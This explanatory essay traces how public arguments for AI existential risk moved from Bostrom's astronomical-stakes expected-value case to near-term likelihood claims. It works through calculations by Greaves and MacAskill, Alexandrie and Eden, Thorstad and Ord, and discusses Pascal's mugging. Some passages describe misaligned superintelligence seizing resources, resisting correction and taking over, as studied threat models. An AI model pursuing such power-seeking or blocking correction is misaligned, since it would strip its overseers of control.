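# How public arguments for AI risk moved from astronomical stakes to near-term likelihood

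## Two ways to argue that AI risk matters

People who want more work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence have made two main public arguments for it. The stakes argument is that so many people could live in the future that even a very small chance of losing them all justifies a large effort to reduce that chance. The likelihood argument is that advanced AI may well cause a catastrophe within a few decades, when most people now alive would still be living. Around 2014, the stakes argument was prominent among the few philosophers, donors and researchers who took the subject seriously. By 2023, the public was mostly hearing the likelihood argument.

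In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Nick Bostrom (2013) estimated how many people could live in the future and concluded that, on one way of reasoning, "even the tiniest reduction of existential risk" is worth more in expectation than saving a billion lives for certain. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) suggested giving people a blunter message: "if you're under ~50, unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know."

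Bostrom's sentence can persuade only a listener who accepts a fair amount of moral philosophy. Bostrom sets out the assumptions: lives usually have positive value, two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and a life counts the same whenever it takes place and whether or not the person exists yet. The listener must also let a tiny probability settle the matter if enough is at stake, but needs to believe almost nothing about AI. Alexander's sentence requires no theory of value, because people already dislike the prospect of dying along with their family. They do have to believe that AI capable of killing everyone could arrive within decades and that its makers could fail to control it, and a sceptic can dispute both as claims about technology.

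### Terms

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a good future. Human extinction is the obvious example, but a regime that blocked all further progress forever would also qualify, even if everyone survived. A war that killed billions would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild. It would fall under global catastrophic risk, which covers very large worldwide loss of life whether or not humanity recovers. The prospect of recovery two centuries later would greatly reassure someone who is counting future lives, but it would be little comfort to someone afraid of dying in the war.

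Expected value is a way of comparing uncertain outcomes by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A one-in-ten chance of saving a hundred people has an expected value of ten lives.

Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of doing good, gave AI safety much of its early money and staff. Many of its members hold some form of longtermism. In a reply to Alexander, the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, distinguished longtermism, which makes protecting the interests of future generations *a* key moral priority, from strong longtermism, which makes it *the* key priority. Critics usually have the strong version in mind. For example, AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, defines longtermism as the idea that far-future effects should outweigh present concerns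 in decisions.

Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or bigger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition leaves open whether such a system thinks like a person or matches people at every task. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker Karnofsky worked for, later found that most people misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" sounds similar.

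P(doom) is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. It began as shorthand on rationalist internet forums and reached the newspapers in 2023. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01% for the machine learning pioneer Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It also warns that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean a permanent loss of human power.

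Most of these people have in mind a catastrophe caused by misalignment. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its makers did not intend, for instance because they specified the goal incorrectly. If the system is capable enough, it may do enormous harm in pursuit of the wrong goal and prevent anyone from correcting it. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gave an early example in which someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

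### The formula behind both arguments

Both arguments fit a single formula:

*value of work = probability of catastrophe × share of that risk the work removes × what is lost*

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky named the three tests that Open Philanthropy applied to any cause: importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance covers the probability and size of the loss. Tractability is the share of the risk that a given amount of money or work removes. Neglectedness affects that share because the first hundred people working on a problem usually achieve more than the next hundred.

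An illustrative calculation shows how either high stakes or a high probability can make AI risk matter. If the probability of catastrophe is 10%, a research programme that removes 1% of the risk lowers it by a tenth of a percentage point. Counting only the 8 billion or so people now alive, the programme would save 8 million lives in expectation. If the probability is 1 in 100,000, the same programme would save 800 lives in expectation, which is worthwhile but not enough to change the world's priorities. Replacing the 8 billion with 10<sup>16</sup>, Bostrom's most conservative figure for future lives, raises the 800 to a billion. The stakes argument can therefore hold at a very low probability because so many lives would be lost, while the likelihood argument doesn't need to count future lives if the probability is high.

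The factors multiply, so a person can accept both arguments. Someone who believes in a 10% risk and in 10<sup>16</sup> future lives gets a larger expected loss than either belief would give alone. An advocate still has to choose which factor to present to an audience.

Neither argument includes an estimate of how much the work would reduce the risk. A 50% chance of disaster is no reason to fund a programme that cannot lower it. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that tractability had long been his biggest reservation, because transformative AI might be more than a century away and work on so distant a technology could easily be futile. He changed his mind partly because he came to think there was a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years, in which case the technical problems of 2016 might still be relevant. An earlier date can therefore raise the value of present work, by making catastrophe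 within a lifetime more probable and today's research more likely to apply. But it also lowers that value by leaving less time to do the research.

### People, organisations and events, 2014 to 2023

Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford that opened in 2005 and closed in 2024. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and writer, co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and warned about misaligned AI well before the topic was respectable. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. 80,000 Hours, a careers service with roots in effective altruism, advises people on how to do good through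 their work. The Center for AI Safety is a San Francisco nonprofit led by the researcher Dan Hendrycks.

In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which brought the subject to general readers. The same year the physicist Stephen Hawking, with Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, warned that AI's long-term impact depends on "whether it can be controlled at all" (quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*). In 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million to distribute to researchers, and Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety, "seven years before ChatGPT", as Coefficient Giving (2025) puts it. In 2016 Karnofsky announced that AI risk would be one of Open Philanthropy's major priorities. Russell published *Human Compatible*, about keeping control of advanced AI, in 2019, and Bostrom's colleague Toby Ord published *The Precipice*,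 a survey of existential risks, in 2020.

Alexander's post dates from April 2022. That August, MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* made the case for longtermism to a wide audience. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and Mannie (2023) reported for Global News that it reached 100 million monthly users in two months. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Within weeks, an open letter asked for a pause in developing anything more powerful. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

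### Replacement or change of emphasis

The writings of the people involved fit poorly with the apparent shift from the stakes argument to the likelihood argument around 2022. In 2002 Bostrom put the probability of existential disaster at no less than 25%, and in the next sentence added that even about 1% would merit serious attention because so much is at stake. In 2013 he called 10–20% for the century a fairly typical estimate among those who had examined the question, though he thought the size of the possible loss was perhaps the strongest reason for concern.

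The Future of Humanity Institute was also collecting forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive while the argument from astronomical stakes was at its height. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016; short version published in 2014) polled experts on when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was even odds by 2040 to 2050.

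Karnofsky's 2016 posts are hard to classify as either kind of argument. He thought transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and wrote that without this belief Open Philanthropy would still have worked on AI but given it lower priority. He did not think the overall likelihood of a globally catastrophic accident was high, but he thought it was high enough to be very important "given the potential stakes".

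People also kept making the stakes argument after the supposed shift to likelihood. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, became a leading advocate of the likelihood argument in 2023. That year he also argued, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (Bengio, 2023), that even a small probability of catastrophe deserves attention because of the possible size of the impact. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes longtermists who still name AI as the leading source of existential risk this century. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human…*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how some longtermists shifted their focus over a decade from extinction to dangers such as extreme concentration of power, which need not kill everyone. The public was hearing more about extinction while this shift took place.

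The likelihood argument still leads in public debate. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman 2026) describes a September 2026 warning by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon that the race to self-improving superintelligence risked human extinction. Coxon's thread drew more than 170 million views within days. Klainerman, a mathematician, finds such predictions irresponsible.

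"Change of emphasis" therefore describes the advocates better than "replacement" does, but it may describe their audiences less well. Someone who first heard about AI risk in May 2023 may never have heard the argument about future generations, and for that person the case depends on the likelihood argument alone.

### The rival explanation: AI progress

The effect of the new emphasis is much harder to establish. After 2022, more students, researchers and officials took AI risk seriously. Advocates had changed their pitch by then, but AI had also visibly improved. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) lists what happened in the year or so before its autumn 2023 survey: the launch of ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, two much-publicised open letters, and the first steps towards regulation in the United States, Britain and the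 European Union. A simple comparison of attitudes before and after that year cannot separate the effect of the new pitch from the effects of these events.

Bengio's own case suggests that the technology changed his mind. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible* and understanding the argument about misalignment. He still believed that AI research was on a good course, because human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away. ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed that belief within months, and his estimate fell to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, had thought smarter-than-human AI was 30 to 50 years off or more, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google,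 Fearing a Coming Dystopia* reports that the new language models, GPT-4 above all, changed his mind. Both explanations rest on the men's own accounts of their thinking, and Russell's argument may still have had a slower influence on Bengio, who might have been less alarmed by ChatGPT if he had never read it.

The survey results follow a similar pattern. In 2016, researchers' combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in 2022 and to 2047 a year later. Between 2022 and 2023, the median probability that researchers gave to human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment stayed at 5%. Progress in AI explains this more easily than persuasion does, since the open letters were about danger and researchers' estimate of danger did not change. The earlier date still strengthens the likelihood argument, because it puts more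 of the same risk within the lifetimes of people now alive.

In a few cases, the dates rule out ChatGPT as the cause. Open Philanthropy made grants in 2015, and Alexander was recommending a change of pitch seven months before ChatGPT's release, although earlier advances in machine learning might explain both. A cleaner test would vary the argument while the technology stays the same. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) comes close to this by surveying an audience at Harvard before and after a single event, too short a time for the technology to change. But the audience's median estimate of AI-caused extinction or severe disempowerment was already in the 40–60% band before the event, compared with 5% among the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed, so the results are a poor guide to how the argument affects people who arrive unconvinced.

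## The argument from the size of the future

The stakes argument began as a calculation about delay. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, observed that stars are burning with nobody using their energy, and estimated how many people it could support. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. Computers running on the energy of one star might perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10<sup>17</sup>. If a simulated brain counts as a person, the supercluster could support 10<sup>38</sup> people at a time, and about 10<sup>29</sup> lives are lost for every second of delay in settling it. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, Bostrom repeated the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star, and the loss was still more than ten trillion lives per second.

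Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though the losses from delay seem to be a reason to develop technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years. Over a billion years, a one-percentage-point chance of losing everything is as bad in expectation as a delay of ten million years, which is longer than any realistic policy could hold back progress. A utilitarian, who wants the total amount of well-being to be as large as possible, should therefore accept almost any delay that makes extinction less likely. *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that later writers often use Bostrom's title phrase for the loss from extinction itself.

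### The premises

In 2013 Bostrom restated the case in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The future could contain an enormous number of people.
2. If those people never exist, that is a correspondingly enormous loss.
3. People alive today can lower the probability of an existential catastrophe.
4. When outcomes are uncertain, the best choice is the one with the highest expected value.
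5. Therefore, lowering that probability even slightly does more good than almost anything else people could do.

Bostrom's most cautious estimate of the number of future people assumes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, without space travel or simulated minds. That gives 10<sup>18</sup> years of human life, or 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a hundred years each. If people settle the rest of the reachable universe, the estimate rises to at least 10<sup>34</sup> years of biological life. With minds running on computers, it rises to 10<sup>54</sup> years, or 10<sup>52</sup> lives.

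These numbers describe what the future could hold. A few lines later, though, Bostrom calls 10<sup>16</sup> lives the *expected* loss from a catastrophe. That follows only if humanity, having avoided the catastrophe, is almost certain to last the billion years, or if the chance of a larger future offsets the chance of a smaller one. Much of the later criticism concerns this step.

Bostrom supports the premise about loss with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between 99% and 100% was much greater, because the survivors' descendants could go on for a billion years. If that whole history were a day, everything so far would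 take up a fraction of a second.

People who refuse to add up lives in this way may still want to prevent extinction. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a shared project that deserves some loyalty. Bostrom also suggests that people may have a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them. But neither idea quantifies the loss, so neither supports the conclusion that a one-in-a-hundred-million reduction in risk is worth more than saving a million lives.

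On the third premise, Bostrom assumes a risk reduction of a certain size. He also says that saving a billion lives would almost certainly change total existential risk, up or down, and that this side effect would matter more than the billion lives. The same multiplication applies to mistakes, so a well-meant project that raised the risk by one in a hundred million would, on these figures, do as much harm as killing a hundred million people.

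The premise about expected value is hardest to defend when the probabilities are tiny. Critics have compared the argument to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money in return for an enormous but extremely unlikely reward.

### The two calculations

Bostrom's cautious calculation takes the 10<sup>16</sup> lives and a reduction in risk of one millionth of one percentage point. A millionth is 10<sup>−6</sup> and a percentage point is 10<sup>−2</sup>, so the reduction is 10<sup>−8</sup>:

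*10<sup>16</sup> lives × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup> lives*

That is a hundred million lives or, in Bostrom's wording, a hundred times the value of a million.

The larger calculation starts from 10<sup>52</sup> lives. Bostrom allows only a 1% chance that this figure is right, and considers a reduction in risk of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10<sup>−20</sup>:

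*10<sup>52</sup> lives × 10<sup>−2</sup> × 10<sup>−20</sup> = 10<sup>30</sup> lives*

Bostrom, however, writes that the reduction is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup>, or 10<sup>20</sup>, lives. The paper's own inputs give a result ten billion times larger.

The slip understates Bostrom's case, but correcting it does not change the conclusion, because 10<sup>20</sup> lives already outweigh any ordinary good. It is still unsettling that an error this large makes no difference. Other inputs matter just as little. For example, allowing a 99% chance that the population estimate is wrong removes only two of its fifty-two zeros. To escape the conclusion, a sceptic would have to find an error of dozens of orders of magnitude in the figures or reject one of the premises.

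### What *Superintelligence* did with the stakes

Neither paper singles out AI. The 2013 article lists machine intelligence alongside biotechnology and molecular nanotechnology as possible sources of existential risk, and the arithmetic is the same for all three. Bostrom made the case about AI specifically in *Superintelligence* (2014), and most of that case concerns what a superintelligent machine would probably do.

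*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* maps the book's central argument, whose main thesis is that an explosion of machine intelligence is a serious possibility and that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of one. Three claims support the thesis. First, a superintelligence would have the means to control the Earth's resources, including people. Second, its intelligence would not determine its final goals, so it could pursue something worthless (the orthogonality thesis). Third, some intermediate aims, such as surviving and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal, so an observer can predict them without knowing what that goal is (the instrumental convergence thesis). Bostrom mostly assumed that the jump in capability would be sudden, which would leave little time to notice and correct a mistake. The chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" brings these arguments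 together.

The size of the future enters the argument as the "cosmic endowment", the matter and energy that a civilisation could use if it colonised space. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes for an online reading group, reports the lower bound in Bostrom's book as 10<sup>85</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>58</sup> simulated human lives. That is a million times the figure he had used a year earlier. The size of the endowment shows how much humanity could lose, but it is not part of the reasoning about why a superintelligence would be dangerous.

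*Superintelligence* therefore fits poorly with the usual story, in which early advocates argued from stakes and later ones from likelihood. Its argument that building a superintelligence would probably go badly does not depend on the cosmic endowment. But the book lacks the urgency of the public case of 2023. It argues that if an intelligence explosion happens, catastrophe is the likely result unless people prepare for it. A reader in 2014 who expected the explosion in 150 years could accept every step and feel no personal danger. That reader would have had to act early out of concern for later generations.

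The usual story better describes what effective altruists were hearing. In August 2015, a year after the book came out, EA Global, the movement's main conference, posted a talk by Bostrom titled "Astronomical stakes". Like the 2003 paper, the talk was about what we lose by delaying technological development.

### The price of a future life

Bostrom had not said how much it costs to reduce the risk by a given amount. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimated this in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They wanted to show that, in the most important decisions people now face, the best options are those that do most for the far future, which they take to begin about a century from now. They compared their estimates with the best charity they could find for people alive today, the distribution of bed nets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

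Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the expected number of future people is 10<sup>24</sup>. Such averages depend almost entirely on the largest future the estimator is willing to consider. They point out that a 50% chance of no future people would only halve the total, while a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds at least 10<sup>32</sup> lives to it. Because they knew some readers would distrust a result that depends on such large futures, they repeated every calculation with a low estimate of 10<sup>18</sup> and a restricted one of 10<sup>14</sup>. The restricted estimate assumes no space settlement, no digital minds, and a human species that lasts about as long as a typical mammal species.

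They put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1% or more, which they consider highly conservative, since expert judgments tend to fall between 1% and 10%. They also estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. Multiplied together, these figures mean that each $1 billion lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. The table shows the expected number of lives saved per $100 for each estimate of the size of the future.

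| Spending | 10<sup>24</sup> future lives | 10<sup>18</sup> future lives | 10<sup>14</sup> future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bed nets (lives saved now) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the restricted estimate, AI work saves a future life for a dollar. On the low estimate it costs a hundredth of a cent.

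The right-hand column shows most clearly that even this careful statement of the stakes argument depends a good deal on likelihood. With a future of ordinary length, asteroid detection and pandemic preparation both fall behind bed nets, and only AI stays ahead, by a factor of 4,000. All three rows in that column use the same number of future people, so AI's lead over the other two risks comes from its higher assumed probability and from how much of the danger a billion dollars is assumed to remove.

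The two AI inputs are also the least well supported numbers in the paper. Greaves and MacAskill write that no hard quantitative evidence exists on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, and the 1% is their own judgment. They also tried assumptions much less favorable to AI safety, with a 0.001% chance of catastrophe, a billion dollars that removes only 0.001% of that risk, and the restricted future. AI safety work then saves 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than bed nets do. They consider that combination of assumptions unreasonable but concede that the matter is contentious. They acknowledge the worry that safety work might backfire, but argue that it would be too pessimistic to think it no more likely to help than to harm. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish the size of the net benefit, and the estimate of lives saved scales with that size.

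These arguments also depend on counting a distant life as much as a present one. With a discount of 1% a year, an endless future at constant population would count for only as much as about a hundred undiscounted years. In 2003 Bostrom thought his conclusion could hold under some discounting. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest rate would defeat theirs, and they defend a rate of zero as the view of nearly all moral philosophers. Economists are more divided. In a survey of specialists that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% agreed with a rate of zero.

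### People who never come to exist

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. Someone who never exists cannot be worse off, so the 10<sup>16</sup> missing lives do not count, though the deaths of people now alive still do.

Bostrom took up this view in 2003. Extinction would shorten the lives of the six billion people then alive by about 40 years each. He judged this a disaster on roughly the same scale as world poverty, hunger and disease, which would make existential risk a very important concern but not one that dominates all others. He then argued that the stakes could still be astronomical. If there is at least a 1% chance that ageing becomes curable soon enough for some people now alive to see the colonisation of space and enjoy billions of years of good life, the expected benefit to them could be so large that protecting it again outweighs almost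 everything else.

Bostrom acknowledges that the simple rule of putting safety first no longer holds under that reply. People waiting for a cure for ageing die while they wait, so a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the danger of rushing against the deaths that delay would cause. The reply also depends on a small chance of a vast reward, and anyone who distrusted that reasoning when the reward went to future generations has little reason to trust it here.

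Greaves and MacAskill make a different reply that applies only to AI. An asteroid would leave nobody behind, but a superintelligence that took over might fill the galaxy with digital workers, or a dictator might use one to rule a large population indefinitely. If the future will be full either way, work on AI affects how well its inhabitants live, and most person-affecting views can take that into account. (The strictest ones treat any two futures with different people in them as incomparable, which Greaves and MacAskill regard as a reason to reject them.)

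The reply works well for permanent dictatorship but less well for the scenario most of the public heard about in 2023, in which AI kills everyone. It then depends on whether the AI systems that succeed humanity have experiences that can go well or badly. Bostrom's 2013 paper describes a future in which machines without consciousness replace humanity and build a rich civilisation with nobody to enjoy it. On a person-affecting view, the only victims would be the people the machines had replaced.

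In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), Gregory Lewis noted that extinction would mean the premature deaths of 7.6 billion people already alive, so fairly small reductions in the risk could be highly cost-effective even if future people count for nothing. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley later developed this point into a full cost-benefit argument.

### Whether humanity recovers from smaller disasters

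Parfit's comparison of the three outcomes depends on a value judgment and also on a prediction that the surviving 1% would eventually rebuild the population, so that humanity would lose its future only by going extinct. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) accept the ethics and the astronomical numbers for the sake of argument, and test the prediction against economists' models of how many children people have.

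Alexandrie and Eden compare the percentage of all present and future lives that a disaster destroys with the percentage of present lives it destroys. For extinction, both are 100%, so the ratio of the first to the second is 1. If humanity always recovers from smaller disasters, their ratio is below 1. Alexandrie and Eden assume governments already divide their money sensibly among the risks to people now alive. If so, a donor who cares about all generations does the most good by spending on the disasters with the highest ratio.

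Only one of Alexandrie and Eden's three models, the Malthusian one, guarantees recovery. In it, natural resources limit the population, so after a disaster each survivor has more land and food, families grow, and the population climbs back to its old ceiling. Most economists consider this a poor account of modern families, who have had fewer children as they have become richer. In the second model, social norms determine family size, and a disaster that kills half of humanity leaves the population at half of what it would otherwise have been, indefinitely. In the third, named after the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker, the loss can even grow. A shortage of workers raises wages, so time spent on children costs more in lost earnings, and people have fewer of them. When Alexandrie and Eden ran this model with standard values, any loss above about 13% of the population grew over time,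 though they warn against relying on the exact result.

Their most robust example is a nuclear war that destroys half the population and half of all factories, machines and buildings. Each survivor has as much equipment as before, so wages stay the same and survivors have no economic reason to change their family size. The population remains 50% lower permanently, and the ratio is 1, the same as for extinction. In a later summary, Alexandrie adds that this is true even in the Malthusian model if the disaster also destroys the same proportion of natural resources.

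They also estimate how many future lives a donation would add. Saving a life with bed nets costs about $5,000, and providing that person with an average share of the world's capital costs another $40,000. If each person saved this way raises the population by the same proportion forever, and there would otherwise be 10<sup>24</sup> future lives, then $100 adds 2.75 × 10<sup>11</sup> lives. That is about a thousand times what Greaves and MacAskill estimated for pandemics. Alexandrie and Eden do not compare their figure with the one for AI, which Greaves and MacAskill had classed separately because an AI takeover need not cause extinction. Assuming the same 10<sup>24</sup> future lives, the AI estimate is a trillion lives per $100, nearly four times the figure for bed nets and capital.

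In 2025 Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad included a version of the paper in their collection *Essays on Longtermism*. A forum post about that chapter, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, objects that nobody can buy protection against disasters of only one size. Spending on pandemic preparedness makes mild, severe and extinction-level epidemics all less likely, so it is harder to rank preventing extinction above or below preventing smaller disasters. The post also notes that Alexandrie and Eden are challenging the claim that preventing extinction is uniquely cost-effective. Preventing extinction could be as valuable as its advocates say and still not be the best use of the next dollar.

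### How long the future has to last

David Thorstad's criticism, in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), lowers the estimated value of preventing extinction. A civilisation that escapes one catastrophe must still survive the risks of every later century. If the risk of extinction is *r* per century, the chance of surviving *N* centuries is (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Bostrom's billion years is ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must be no more than about two in a million. Many longtermists estimate the risk this century at 15–20%.

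The expected size of the future follows from the same reasoning. If each century contains *v* lives and the risk stays constant, the expected number of lives still to come is

*v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − r)<sup>3</sup> + …] = v × (1 − r) / r*

When the risk per century, *r*, is 20%, this equals four centuries' worth of people. With a billion lives per century, Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> shrinks to four billion, half the world's present population. A risk of 1% per century gives about 10<sup>11</sup> lives.

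A high risk that never falls weakens the stakes argument, because the people saved today would probably have few descendants. Someone who believes in both a high risk now and an astronomically large future must expect the risk to drop to almost nothing and stay there. Thorstad calls this the Time of Perils hypothesis. Bostrom had given some reasons for it in 2013. A civilisation with independent colonies in space could not lose everyone in one disaster, it would have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover, and superintelligent advisers could help it foresee threats. On this account, AI is the main danger now but could also help make later centuries safe.

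When Thorstad posted *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Toby Ord replied that Bostrom's argument needs only a small chance, say one in a million, that the risk ever becomes that low. Ord thought the true chance was much higher. The nautilus family has survived for 500 million years, so very low extinction rates occur in nature. The work Bostrom is evaluating also only has to get humanity through the present danger so that the risk can still drop later, and does not have to cause that drop itself.

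Ord is right that the work need not cause the drop, but a one-in-a-million chance of lasting safety is too small for Bostrom's cautious calculation. It reduces the expected number of future lives from 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup>, so the reduction in risk that was worth a hundred million lives is now worth a hundred. To restore the original result, an advocate needs to assume either a substantial chance of lasting safety or the colonised galaxies that Bostrom left out of the cautious calculation.

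Thorstad's own worked example concerns pandemics. One published model of biosecurity spending puts the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad added a 20% risk per century from all causes and assumed that the spending reduces risk only in the present century, the cost rose to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with roughly $100 for the best global health charities. For AI, Thorstad's formula gives 4 × 10<sup>10</sup> future lives in Greaves and MacAskill's restricted scenario at the same 20% risk. If each billion dollars reduces risk by their figure of one in 100,000 and protects only those lives, the cost is $2,500 a life, still slightly cheaper than bed nets. But a small change in the two AI inputs, for which there is no hard evidence, could erase that advantage.

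Thorstad also objects that longtermists estimate how many people the Earth or the galaxy could support, whereas demographers ask how many children people will have. Birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries. According to one projection, if the world average settles at 1.66 children per woman, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. Ord doubted that anyone should extrapolate present birth rates over millions of years. He agreed that longtermists should include permanent population decline among their scenarios, but expected it to make little difference to the average, because the few scenarios with enormous populations would still dominate it.

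Ord thought this suggested a better objection than any of Thorstad's three. The longtermists' estimates might be roughly correct as expected values and still be a poor guide to action, because so much of the value comes from extreme and unlikely futures. He thought there was a decent case against comparing options by expected value when that happens.

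## The objection to tiny probabilities, 2012 to 2016

In 2023, Ord suggested that the stakes argument relies too heavily on extreme and unlikely futures. Donors and researchers had been arguing about this objection since at least 2012, usually under the name Pascal's mugging.

### How the mugging works

The journalist Dylan Matthews gave a simple version in a 2015 article for the news site Vox, which Ball (2021), in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)*, quotes. A wizard turns up and announces that humanity will go extinct unless you give him $10 for a spell. You don't believe him, but you can't be completely certain that he is lying, so suppose you allow him one chance in 10<sup>20</sup>. If 10<sup>52</sup> people could live in the future, the expected value of paying is

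*10<sup>52</sup> lives × 10<sup>−20</sup> = 10<sup>32</sup> lives*

The same $10 spent on bed nets would save about 0.0025 lives, so it seems you should pay.

Being more sceptical doesn't help much. At one chance in 10<sup>40</sup>, paying still saves a trillion lives in expectation. If you settled on odds low enough to make the spell a bad buy, the wizard could easily describe an even bigger future, and you would need a reason to lower the odds in proportion.

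Nothing in the calculation depends on evidence. A rival wizard could claim that the spell itself will kill everyone, and by the same arithmetic you should keep your $10. Matthews complained that "you could use this logic to defend just about anything". Each step looks reasonable on its own: treating no claim as strictly impossible, preferring to save more lives rather than fewer, and multiplying the probability by the number of lives. Most people still refuse to pay, which suggests that one of the steps is wrong, though it doesn't show which.

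Bostrom's larger calculation, with 10<sup>52</sup> lives and a 10<sup>−20</sup> reduction in risk, has the same form. A defender can reasonably answer that the evidence for danger from AI is far better than the evidence for magic spells. But the defender then has to show how good that evidence is and how probable the danger is, and can no longer say that any probability would be enough.

### Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

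GiveWell mostly evaluated international aid charities, but donors had repeatedly asked it to look at the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend it. Most of his reasons were unrelated to the size of the future.

The institute hoped to develop a theory that would let programmers give a superintelligent machine goals in harmony with human wishes. Karnofsky thought switching on such a machine would have a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety. He argued that a small mistake could be fatal and that nobody could test the theory first. He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI that works as a tool. Google Maps, for example, finds and displays the best route, and the driver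 decides whether to take it. He complained about the institute's lack of impressive endorsements, and about a theft in 2009 of nearly $119,000 from an organisation with a budget of $541,000. If the institute's theory affected the risk of extinction at all, he expected it to raise the risk.

Supporters often told Karnofsky that the institute's goal was important enough to make it a good investment "even at a tiny probability of success". He called this a form of Pascal's mugging. His other criticisms point to a practical weakness in the argument. A project with a mistaken theory has some chance of doing harm, and anyone who multiplies its chance of success by 10<sup>52</sup> lives has to multiply its chance of harm by the same number. Whether to support the project then depends on which chance is larger, and judging that requires evidence about the project.

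Karnofsky noted that the most prominent people associated with the institute, including Yudkowsky, also rejected the argument from tiny probabilities. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft of Karnofsky's critique and said its complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute had yet to answer clearly in writing.

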